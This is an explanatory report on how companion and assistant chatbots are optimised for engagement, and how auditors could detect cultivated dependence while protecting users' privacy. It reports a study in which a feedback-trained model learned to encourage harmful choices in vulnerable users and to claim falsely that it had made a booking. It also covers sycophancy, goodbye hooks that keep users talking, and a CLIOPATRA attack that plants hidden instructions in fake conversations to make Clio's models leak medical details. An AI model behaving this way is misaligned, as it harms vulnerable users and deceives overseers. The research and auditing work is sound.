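Some makers of social chatbots openly select for engagement, as Microsoft did when it judged XiaoIce by turns per session. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai selected for engagement with a reward model, without changing the chatbot itself. The chatbot generated four possible replies to each message, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

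The reward model learned from what earlier users did after each reply. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back, so the last reply in every conversation counted as a failure, whether the user left out of boredom or because she got what she came for. That rule scores "You're leaving already?" above a kind, plain goodbye that ends the conversation, provided the user answers the question, even just to say goodbye again.

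Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with a version that had none. The table gives the relative change in each measure over 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

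Choosing replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring people back a month later. Some of the extra length probably had little value to users, although each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. In other tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. None of the reported measures covers users' well-being, so the gains in retention could come from better entertainment, dependence or both.

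Irvine and colleagues call retention "the overall metric that commercial entities will often aim to optimise". A follow-up paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Chai, Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concedes that retention may not match what is really of interest. It proposes adding time spent per user, another measure of engagement. On both measures, a random mixture of three small models beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5.

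Meta has used a more elaborate process for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the underlying model, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. They state their goal as improving the breadth and depth of engagement:

- Breadth = average, across all users in a test, of the share of periods (such as days) in which the user was active
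- Depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all

Someone active on three days of a seven-day test contributes 3/7 to breadth. Depth needs more care because it leaves out people who stay away. If three users send 2, 10 and 12 messages, depth is 8. If a new version drives away the first user and the others carry on as before, depth rises to 11, although nobody is using the product more. Breadth would fall, so the two measures have to be read together.

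Meta launched the product in July 2024 and then released eight more versions. In week-long A/B tests, seven of them raised both measures, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. Meta's reward model had scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time in conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time in internal conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the chatbot too hard on an imperfect prediction of what people would like. They now try to keep that rate below 65%. The limit guards against errors in the reward model's predictions of engagement, but it doesn't protect users from engagement that is bad for them.

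### Why Meta didn't train directly on user signals

Nie and colleagues also built models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or press thumbs-up. They decided against using these predictions as a direct reward, because they found four ways in which training could exploit them:

- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so the predictor favours flattery.
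- Users seldom rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so it favours long answers over questions.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract a different mix of ratings from others, so it can score the kind of conversation instead of the reply.
- A user who was already pleased tends to stay pleased, so a reply gets credit for what came before it.

Meta instead used the predictions to help rank possible replies, and the highest-ranked replies became training examples. This weakens the influence of user signals, but a reply likely to keep someone talking still has a better chance of becoming an example. The main reward came from trained annotators, who also compared replies by how engaging they were.

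The reward formula doesn't fully show what training will favour. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply, because it copied and amplified the style of earlier messages. They also found that when they picked training conversations by low reward scores, role-play and romantic conversations were overrepresented fourfold. Long conversations got lower scores for reasons unrelated to quality. Meta changed the selection method, but a technical choice like this can shift training towards intimate conversations without anyone intending it.

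Nie and colleagues list response metrics including unnecessary refusals, preachy tone, emojis and repetition, and Meta separately checked for safety violations. None of the listed metrics would show whether users were lonelier or found it harder to stop using the product, so the A/B tests can't reveal whether engagement conflicted with welfare.

### Predicting a return within six hours

A company can also select versions before any user has seen them. Meta has more candidate versions than it can test on users, and *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast which ones would raise engagement. The researchers trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether the user would start a new session within six hours of the last one. Each candidate then answered the same 4,832 prompts, and the researchers combined the classifier's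 scores with other information about the candidate to forecast its A/B test result.

They checked the method against 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. The main test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after they had settled the formula. The method made 75 clear predictions, and the A/B tests showed a clear effect in the predicted direction for 58 of them and no clear effect for the other 17. The predictions were less accurate for candidates of similar capability, with 25 matches out of 42, and Meta mostly uses the method for those comparisons.

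Li and colleagues write, "The optimization target is not user welfare." They point out that a return within six hours doesn't distinguish someone who found the assistant useful from someone who came back because it hadn't helped. They recommend using the forecast only to choose which candidates to test, and using experiments and human review to decide which to launch.

A company also selects when it decides which candidates to test. A candidate that solves people's problems in a single visit, so that few of them need to return that day, may get a low forecast and never be tested. Nobody would then learn that users were better off with it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that screening could discard candidates that would have helped users, and they recommend that people review the lowest-ranked ones instead of rejecting them automatically. An investigator who looks only at completed A/B tests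 would miss this screening stage.

### Manipulation learned from feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how far training on users' reactions could go wrong. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models. In mock therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good feedback if the model supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to encourage these users.

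Most real people wouldn't reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did. Even when only 2% rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background descriptions of the users who rewarded it implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints. The reward did not explicitly refer to vulnerable people, but it was higher when the chatbot treated them differently.

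Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and in the 2% case they detected nothing. Adding safety examples to the training data improved test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot had to book a trip with a faulty tool. The chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip, whereas without the filter it had learned to claim falsely that it had made the booking.

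The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, training was too unstable to increase the harm noticeably. Their experiments therefore don't show that a model would learn to make people dependent over months. They also illustrate why an average can mislead. If welfare falls by 10 points among 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the average falls by only 0.2 points.

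Five months later, HH provided a real case of feedback training that produced sycophancy, though nobody has shown that it singled out vulnerable users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with real people in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. A company could use such a test as a guardrail before a launch, but the test wouldn't show which reward had taught the model the tactics.

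It is also unclear what a reward based on conversation length would teach today's models. In the logs studied by Moore and colleagues, conversations continued for longer after romantic messages and claims of sentience. The reward might teach models to produce such messages, but only if the messages caused the extra length.

### Comparing launch rates

A company's own experiments can show what it selects for, because in some of them its goals conflict. An auditor with access to the records could proceed as follows:

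1. List every experiment over a period such as two years, including abandoned ones, and every candidate that screening eliminated before it reached users.
2. Record how each experiment changed the return rate and a welfare guardrail, such as the share of users who want to cut down and can't.
3. Find the experiments in which the return rate and welfare clearly moved in opposite directions.
4. Compare how often the company launched the new version in each group.

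In this invented log, "welfare fell" means that the guardrail got worse.

| Return rate | Welfare | Tests | Launched | Launch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Fell | 40 | 31 | 78% |
| Fell | Rose | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Rose | Rose | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Fell | Fell | 20 | 2 | 10% |

In the first two rows, the return rate and welfare moved in opposite directions. The company launched 31 of the 40 versions that brought people back but left them worse off, and only 6 of the 40 that left people better off but lowered the return rate. The gap is 62.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The first and third rows show that welfare made little difference when the return rate rose. The company launched 78% of the versions that lowered welfare and 80% of those that didn't.

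In effect, this company selects for versions that bring users back, at the expense of their welfare. The log doesn't prove that managers looked at the return rate when they decided. Versions that raised it may also have been faster, cheaper to run or better at coding, and managers may have launched them for those reasons. The auditor should compare tests with similar changes in speed, cost and accuracy, and read the notes from launch meetings. The size of the changes also matters, since a large gain in usefulness could justify a slight fall in welfare.

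Noise in the welfare measure could also produce a misleading gap. If the measure went up or down at random, the first row would contain versions that raised the return rate and the second would contain versions that lowered it, with no real difference in welfare between them. The gap would show only that the company prefers high return rates. This is why the changes in step 3 have to be clear. An auditor should also check that the 80 conflicts didn't all come from one team testing minor variations of one feature.

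The same procedure can also clear a company. If this one had launched 6 versions from the first row and 31 from the second, that would support its claim that it cares about users returning only as a sign of usefulness.

### What missing welfare measures hide

HH wouldn't appear in that table, because OpenAI had no welfare measure to compare with its return rate. Suppose the invented company ran another 200 tests in which the return rate rose and nobody measured welfare, and launched 150 of those versions, bringing its total launches to 237. Welfare is known to have fallen in 33 of the 237, or 14%. If it also fell in all 150 unmeasured versions, the true share would be 77%.

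The auditor should report unmeasured launches in a separate row and check which features they involve. If the company surveys users about a new spreadsheet tool but not about notifications or companion characters, it lacks data on the features where dependence is most likely.

A poor measure of welfare can hide as much harm as having no measure. If the company counted thumbs-up ratings as welfare, a sycophantic version would probably fall in the row where both measures rose. A seven-day test can't detect harm that takes a month to develop. A few vulnerable users barely affect an average, so the auditor should also ask for separate results for the heaviest users and for people who had already said they were struggling to cut down.

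### Selection without intent

A company can select for user dependence without anyone there wanting it. An engineer submits ten versions of the assistant with slightly different tones, an analyst reports which one brought the most people back, and a manager launches it. They may not realise that version won partly because lonely users found it harder to leave.

The harm from each launch can also be too small to detect. Suppose 10% of users want to cut down and can't, and each new version adds 0.1 percentage points. The company would need about 1.4 million survey answers per version to detect that reliably in a single test. Every test would appear to show no effect on welfare, so none would count as a conflict. After 25 launches, the share would have risen to 12.5%. The company could detect the cumulative change by keeping a randomly chosen group on an old version for a year, although that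 group would miss a year of improvements.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines chatbots used for mental-health support, argues that companies' accountability should be judged by whether they recognise sycophancy as foreseeable, treat it as a safety problem and refuse to let engagement outweigh the risks to vulnerable people, rather than by their intent. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

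*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, citing some of its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and build dependency. These are allegations, and a lopsided launch log wouldn't prove them, because it would look the same whether managers wanted dependence or had never thought about it. To establish intent, an investigator would need to know when managers first learned that users' welfare was falling, and whether they kept launching the same kind of version afterwards.

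## Weighing the signals together

To judge whether a product cultivates dependence, an investigator has to combine several kinds of evidence. A launch log can show that a company puts return rates ahead of welfare, and a survey can find dependent users, but neither alone can show that the product made users dependent. Most of the numbers will come from the company under investigation, so the last column of this table covers how easily the company could manipulate each one.

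| Signal | What helpful reliance predicts | What cultivated dependence predicts | How easily the company could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return rate | High if problems recur, low if one visit solves them | High, including after failed tasks and with no task in mind | Very easily, by sending notifications |
| Wrong answers accepted | Steady or falling | Rising | Fairly easily, by testing with obvious errors |
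| Liking and wanting | They move together, or enjoyment fades while usefulness holds up | Wanting grows while enjoyment and usefulness fall | Fairly easily, by surveying only contented users |
| Role the user gives the assistant | Varied, and users still mention other help | Drifts towards sole confidant | Fairly easily, by changing the classifier |
| Hooks at goodbye | Rare | Common, and users leave sooner without them | Easily, by training away only the phrases that the test looks for |
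| A pause in access | Tasks wait or get done another way | Craving, and broken pauses with nothing to finish | Fairly easily, by recruiting people who find it easy to stop |
| Launch record | Versions that help users go out even if return rates fall | Versions that raise return rates go out even if welfare falls | With difficulty, if staff recorded results and reasons at the time |

The return rate is the weakest signal, because a high rate is consistent with both explanations and the company can raise it at will. The launch record is much harder to fake, but a company can make it uninformative by never measuring welfare.

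### Two assistants with the same return rate

Alder and Birch are invented general-purpose assistants. In each case, 60% of users come back within a week.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return within a week | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted, January and June | 30%, then 27% | 30%, then 44% |
| Users who enjoy it less but want it more after eight weeks | 1% | 4% |
| Hooks per 100 goodbyes | 2 | 35 |
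| Launches among 20 versions that raised the return rate but lowered welfare | 3 | 15 |
| Launches among 20 versions that lowered the return rate but raised welfare | 14 | 3 |

People probably come back to Alder because it helps them. Its users have become slightly better at catching its mistakes. The share of users who enjoy it less but want it more is 1%, about what noise alone would produce if the survey's cutoffs are strict. Its makers usually launch the version that leaves people better off, even when that somewhat lowers the return rate.

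Birch looks worse on every measure except the return rate. Each result could have an innocent explanation, such as harder questions in June, two stressful months at work, role-play that users asked for, or new versions that were also faster. It would be quite a coincidence if all of them were true at once, and simple arithmetic shows how much the combination should count.

### Combining the evidence as odds

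A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another:

Likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if the product cultivates dependence ÷ chance of this evidence if it doesn't

If 60% of companies that cultivate dependence had launch records as lopsided as Birch's, and 15% of other companies did, the record would have a ratio of 4. To combine several pieces of evidence, the investigator multiplies the starting odds by each ratio. If she believes, before looking at Birch, that one in five assistants of this kind cultivates dependence, her starting odds are 1 to 4.

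| Evidence about Birch | Ratio | Odds afterwards | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 60% weekly return rate | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Liking falls while wanting grows | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Hooks at goodbye | 3 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Launch record | 4 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

A 60% return rate is equally likely under both explanations, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged. The calculation omits the wrong answers because people can lose a skill with any good tool, even if its maker did nothing to encourage reliance. The wrong answers matter more for judging how much harm the reliance does.

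These ratios are illustrative, and no one has measured them. To measure them, researchers would need a group of assistants already known to cultivate dependence and another group known not to. Published results suggest that some signs are weak evidence when seen in one person. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, liking fell and wanting rose in roughly 25% of people using warm chatbots and 21% of those using cold ones, so seeing this pattern in one person would favour the warm version by a ratio of only about 1.2.

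Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the signals are independent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the equivalent assumption in medicine a strong one, because two tests must be unrelated both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. Birch's signals may well fail this condition. A very warm persona could make the assistant plead when users say goodbye and also make users miss the assistant. The survey result would then partly duplicate the evidence from the hooks.

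Food scientists face the same problem when several laboratory tests suggest that a honey is fake. *Honey authenticity* describes a cautious solution of counting only one of two strongly related findings. If the investigator keeps the hooks (3) and drops liking and wanting (2), the odds become 1/4 × 1 × 3 × 4, or 3 to 1, which lowers the probability from 86% to 75%. If the two signals overlap only partly, the right probability will usually lie between those two figures.

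The starting odds matter at least as much. An investigator who thinks that only one in 20 such assistants cultivates dependence would start at odds of 1 to 19. The same evidence would then raise her estimate to 56%, or to 39% if she dropped the weaker signal. She should therefore state her starting odds and show how the result changes with different ones. How sure she needs to be depends on what she wants to do. Odds of 3 to 1 are ample reason for Birch's makers to remove the hooks for some randomly chosen users, because little is lost if the suspicion is wrong, but they are a poor basis for a public accusation.

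### Small groups that averages hide

An average can improve while a small group gets much worse. If a new version raises well-being by 2 points for 95% of users and lowers it by 20 points for the other 5%, the average rises by 0.9 points.

A company can look for such a group by comparing, across randomly assigned versions, the share of users whose well-being fell by more than, say, 10 points. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), which describes work at LinkedIn, proposes calculating an inequality index for each version as well as the average. Such an index of time spent could show that a version's extra use was concentrated in a few people. It wouldn't show whether they were dependent, so the company would still have to survey them.

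Data cleaning can remove the users that a dependency metric is meant to detect. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, describe a Microsoft experiment that lengthened a slide show on the MSN homepage from 12 slides to 16. Engagement appeared to fall because some people had become so active that a filter classed them as bots and excluded them from the results. An assistant company that discards accounts with 500 messages a day as automated could exclude its most dependent users from its data in the same way.

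Splitting users into groups can also mislead. In another Microsoft experiment, on Bing, sessions per user rose both among people who saw a certain kind of link and among people who didn't, yet the overall figure didn't change. The new version had moved some people from the first group to the second. They were less active than the first group's average but more active than the second's, so both averages rose. A company that wants separate results for heavy users should define them by their use before the test began, because the new version may change who counts as a heavy user.

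### Users who leave, and users who were already vulnerable

People who quit disappear from most usage statistics. Suppose 1,000 people start with a well-being score of 60. After three months, 200 have fallen to 40 and left, while the other 800 have risen to 62. A survey inside the app would show a gain of 2 points, although the average for all 1,000 has fallen by 2.4.

Departures can also make a product look worse than it is. Suppose 5% of users are dependent, and over a year 10% of them leave while half of all other users do. The dependent share of those who remain rises to 8.7%, even though nobody has become more dependent. The company should compare everyone it originally assigned to each version, including people who have since left.

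Following the same users over a long period is hard. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, but only 439 replied to the follow-up about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The main analysis included these 108 with their use set to zero, and repeating it without them gave consistent results. The paper also applied a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to reply and adjusts for it, but this depends on assumptions about the 743 people who didn't reply.

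A different problem with short tests is that they over-represent heavy users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days, chosen at random. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two thirds of them heavy users, even though heavy users make up only half of all users. Doubling the length of a test usually only halves this bias.

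Vulnerable people may use a product differently from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people with existing mental health problems may both use AI more heavily and be more susceptible to harm from it. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people with smaller social networks didn't use chatbots more intensively overall, but they were more likely to seek companionship from them and disclosed more about themselves. Adjusting for total use would therefore miss some of the differences between users.

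Random assignment deals with this problem when a company compares two versions of one product, but it can't help when comparing Alder with Birch. If Birch attracts lonelier people, its 4% may partly reflect how lonely they already were. That wouldn't excuse the hooks, though, since lonely users may find it hardest to refuse a plea to stay.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that monetary measures stopped working as guides once central banks adopted them as targets. The usual wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," dates from 1997, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

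Suppose Birch's managers tell engineers to cut hooks from 35 per 100 goodbyes to 5. The engineers train the model to avoid every phrase on the classifier's list. It learns to reply, "Sleep well. I've had a thought about your father, but it can wait." The classifier labels this a polite goodbye, but the user stays to hear the thought. The hook count reaches its target, but people stay as long as before.

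*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. It proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. For example, if a developer tests 1,000 versions of an assistant and picks the one with the highest return rate, that version will be useful as long as return rate and usefulness never differ by much. But if a few versions bring people back by making them anxious to check, the developer will probably pick one of those.

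A company can reduce the problem by keeping some measures out of training and out of staff targets, and by pairing each measure with another that is hard to change with the same trick. The hook count, for example, pairs well with the number of messages people send after saying goodbye. A separate team could hold the survey results until the launch candidates are final.

### Guardrails and long tests

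A company that uses a welfare measure as a guardrail has to decide how much decline it will accept. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that teams at Microsoft expect a new feature to make guardrails such as page loading time slightly worse, but the company generally doesn't allow them to get much worse.

An ordinary statistical test would block a version only if the harm were clear. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which draws on practice at Spotify, recommends a non-inferiority test for guardrails. A version passes only if there is evidence that any harm is smaller than a limit set in advance. Suppose 10% of Birch's users want to cut down and can't, and its makers will accept a rise of less than 0.5 percentage points. They survey 7,000 users of each version and find a rise of 0.1 points, with a margin of error of 1 point. An ordinary test wouldn't block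 the new version, but the true rise could be as large as 1.1 points, so it fails the non-inferiority test. With 77,000 answers per version, the margin would be 0.3 points and the same 0.1-point rise would pass.

Companies also differ on what happens when a version fails a check. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system for testing recommendation algorithms in which a version that breaches a guardrail goes to human reviewers, who can still approve it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. This is reasonable for loading times. With dependence, the gain in return rate might come partly from people who can't stop, so the harm would strengthen the case for approval. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a conversational product, under which a rise in distress or complaints would have stopped the experiment.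 That rule is better for dependence, and if a company does allow exceptions, someone should have to sign a written reason for each.

Tests also need to run long enough. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the launch decision after two weeks matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But when Facebook sent people fewer, more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the platform at first and more after a year.

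This offers only limited reassurance about dependence, because the long-term outcomes the experts had in mind were mostly business results, such as daily active users six months later. A product that people can't stop using would also do well on those. Sigerson and colleagues also describe how a short-term measure can stop predicting a long-term outcome. Activity on day 7 may have predicted activity on day 60 in past tests, but a company that starts sending a notification every seven days will raise day 7 activity without necessarily raising day 60 activity. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

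*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms with recommendation algorithms keep a randomly chosen group of users on an unchanged version for at least 12 months, start a new group each year and publish the combined results. The group would still receive changes made purely to prevent immediate harm. Outsiders should audit the experiment, because a company could make the new version look better by neglecting the old one.

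AI assistants are harder to test this way because a year-old model may be much less capable than its successor. A company could give the comparison group the new model but keep the old notifications, persona and goodbyes. This would separate the effect of those features from the effect of better answers, but only if the new model could reproduce the old persona and goodbyes.

### The smallest set worth logging

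Moehring and colleagues set a minimum list of measures for recommendation algorithms: return rates after one, six and 12 months, user surveys, and measures of well-being or harm. An assistant also gives advice and converses with users, so its makers need to record more about its answers and conduct. They can leave out session length and thumbs-up ratings, which reveal little about dependence. Labels for the user's role are useful but noisy, and they require a classifier to process intimate conversations. Paid pauses are expensive, so a company could use them only when another measure raises concern.

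The five remaining measures together cover whether users are dependent, whether the assistant contributes to that dependence, and whether the company selects for it.

| What to log | When | Why it is in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Returns without a notification, split by whether the last task was solved | Continuously | Means little alone, but the company needs it to find versions that raise returns and lower welfare |
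| Wrong answers accepted, in tests with known errors | For each major version | Detects weakened judgment, which users may not notice in themselves |
| Enjoyment, usefulness, urge to use, regret and failed attempts to cut down, from a random sample that includes people who left | Every eight weeks | Gives the most direct evidence of dependence; Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) treats widespread regret or loss of self-control as a sign that a design is failing its users |
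| Hooks per 100 goodbyes, and how many fewer messages people send when the company removes them at random | For each version | Connects what users do to something the assistant does |
| Every launch decision, with the results above and the reasons given at the time | For every test, including abandoned ones | Shows what the company chooses when return rates and welfare conflict |

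## How outsiders could audit without reading conversations

A company could log all five measures and publish only the favourable ones, so outsiders need to be able to check them. Users will reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations, but for most of the evidence an auditor needs either no conversation text or only a program's labels of it.

| Measure | What the auditor needs | Conversation text involved |
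|---|---|---|
| Returns without a notification | Event times and notification records | None |
| Whether the last task was solved | A classifier's labels, or users' answers to a follow-up question | Yes, for the labels |
| Wrong answers accepted | Results of tests with known errors | Only from volunteers |
| Enjoyment, urge to use, regret, failed attempts to cut down | Survey answers | None |
| Hooks at goodbye | A classifier's labels, or replies to test accounts | Yes, for the labels |
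| Launch decisions | Test results, decisions and reasons | None |

Launch records contain trade secrets but nothing that a user wrote. Auditors can measure return patterns from event counts alone, which are easy to supply but don't explain much. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used the number of messages each user sent on each day since the product's launch. People who signed up earlier sent more messages, and use per active user grew in every sign-up group. The researchers attribute the growth to better models and to people gradually finding new uses, but growing dependence would have produced the same pattern.

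Surveys can add information that usage counts lack. Phang and colleagues surveyed users through a pop-up inside ChatGPT and used an identifier to link power users' answers to their usage. An auditor could do this with her own questions, but she should also choose who receives them. Otherwise the company could show the pop-up only to people who have just finished a successful coding session.

Usage records can expose people even if they contain no conversation text. A log might show that someone began opening a companion app at 3 a.m. in the week her husband moved out. Even a list of the days someone was active can identify them, because 30 days allow more than a billion combinations of active and inactive days. A colleague who knows when someone was travelling without a phone might pick out the right row. The auditor should therefore have totals calculated on the company's computers rather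 than take away a file of individual histories.

### Labelling conversations inside the company

For measures that depend on text, a program can read the conversations and pass on only grouped results. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this, which works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
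2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and an algorithm sorts them into groups.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. A language model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A last check removes any summary that still contains private information.

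To test the groupings' accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is not a good reason to refuse this kind of audit.

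Recognising dependence is harder than recognising a topic. When Sharma and colleagues applied Clio to 1.5 million Claude conversations, their screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs of any problem they studied. The rest never reached the model that rated severity, so the published rates are probably somewhat too low.

Sharma and colleagues also published their full instructions to the rating model, which help an auditor more than extra precision in the results would. She can read what counts as dependence, run the same instructions on public conversations and compare the labels with her own judgment. She can also ask the company to run a changed version. If the model flags 0.1% of conversations for dependence under the company's wording, and 0.4% under a version that also counts "I'd rather talk to you than my friends", neither figure is wrong,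 and a public report should include both.

Outsiders have already used Claude's usage data to answer their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) and received only the grouped results. Anthropic could object to what they wrote on four grounds: users' privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The Stanford group found that people usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it verbatim, which is relevant to an audit of how much users defer to Claude.

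When a model answers questions about conversations that an auditor can't read, the wording of those questions matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one. If an auditor asked "In what way does this user depend on the assistant?", the model might answer that someone who wanted a soup recipe can't cook without help. The question should allow the answer "no sign of dependence". The research groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading groupings on Claude's data.

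Anthropic also reviewed every group before sharing it. It removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, which covered 3% to 4.3% of conversations, and told the researchers why. It dropped one of Oxford's questions entirely because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading results. These shares are small for a study of how people work with Claude, but they could include every case of something that affects perhaps 0.15% of users. An auditor would therefore need to know the size of each missing group as well as why it was removed.

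The pilot was independent research but not an audit, because Anthropic chose the partners, drew the samples, ran the tool and made the final decision on what to share. Each study also used a single random sample of conversations, so nobody could see whether the same people had changed over six months. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows users over time.

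### Whether grouped summaries protect people

To test privacy in the pilot, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London the results, a description of the threats to guard against, and two weeks to try to identify users. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because some of the software's distinctive wording remained in the summary. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

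In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz argue that this kind of protection can fail badly. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and submits many fake conversations that resemble the one the person probably had. The fakes contain hidden instructions for Clio's models to keep the medical details. If the real conversation is grouped with the fakes, the group is just large enough to be kept, and its summary reveals the person's illness. The attack succeeded for up to 65% of the targets, and it was almost never wrong when it named an illness with confidence.

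Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know the question or the dates in advance, and the fake conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, and people they talk to, may know a study's design. Anthropic's argument seems reasonable for three trusted partners whose study dates stay secret until afterwards, but it would be much weaker for regular audits with published questions and fixed dates.

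### Approved queries in a clean room

A data clean room lets people run calculations on records that they can't view or copy. Chatterji and colleagues used one to compare how people in different occupations use ChatGPT. An outside vendor held job and education data for about 130,000 users. A committee of six co-authors, and then the vendor, had to approve the code for each calculation. The vendor allowed results only for groups of at least 100 users, so a group of 99 anaesthetists would have been counted in a broader category such as medical professionals.

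Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, so this was not an outside audit, but an outside auditor could use the same arrangement. The auditor would write the code, and the company would check it for privacy problems. The company could use that check as a veto, so the two sides should agree beforehand on the permitted reasons for refusal, and the auditor should publish a list of what the company refused.

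Approved code still runs only on the records it is given. For their samples of classified messages, Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. Each exclusion has a good reason, but together they could remove many of the people an auditor of dependence is looking for, such as a man who closes his account to break the habit, or a 15-year-old who talks to the assistant all night. Suppose that 0.15% of the included users are dependent, but that the exclusions remove a tenth of all users and 1% of those are dependent. The true rate is then 0.235%, more than 50% higher than the rate among included users. The company should at least report how many accounts each exclusion removes and how often those people used the product.

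Minimum group sizes can hide data that auditors need. If 1,500 attached users are spread over ten countries and five age bands, the average cell contains 30 people, and a minimum of 100 would hide most or all of the cells. The rule also doesn't fully protect individuals. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, which reveals that the one missing conversation showed high frustration. An auditor could also learn about a particular person by requesting a total with and without them and subtracting.

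### Differential privacy, with numbers

Differential privacy defeats such subtraction by adding random noise to each published result. It guarantees that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) protect people better. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so an observer learns very little about whether a given person is in the count.

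One person can change a count of users by at most 1. The usual method for such a count draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero:

Published count = true count + noise

Standard deviation of the noise = √2 ÷ ε

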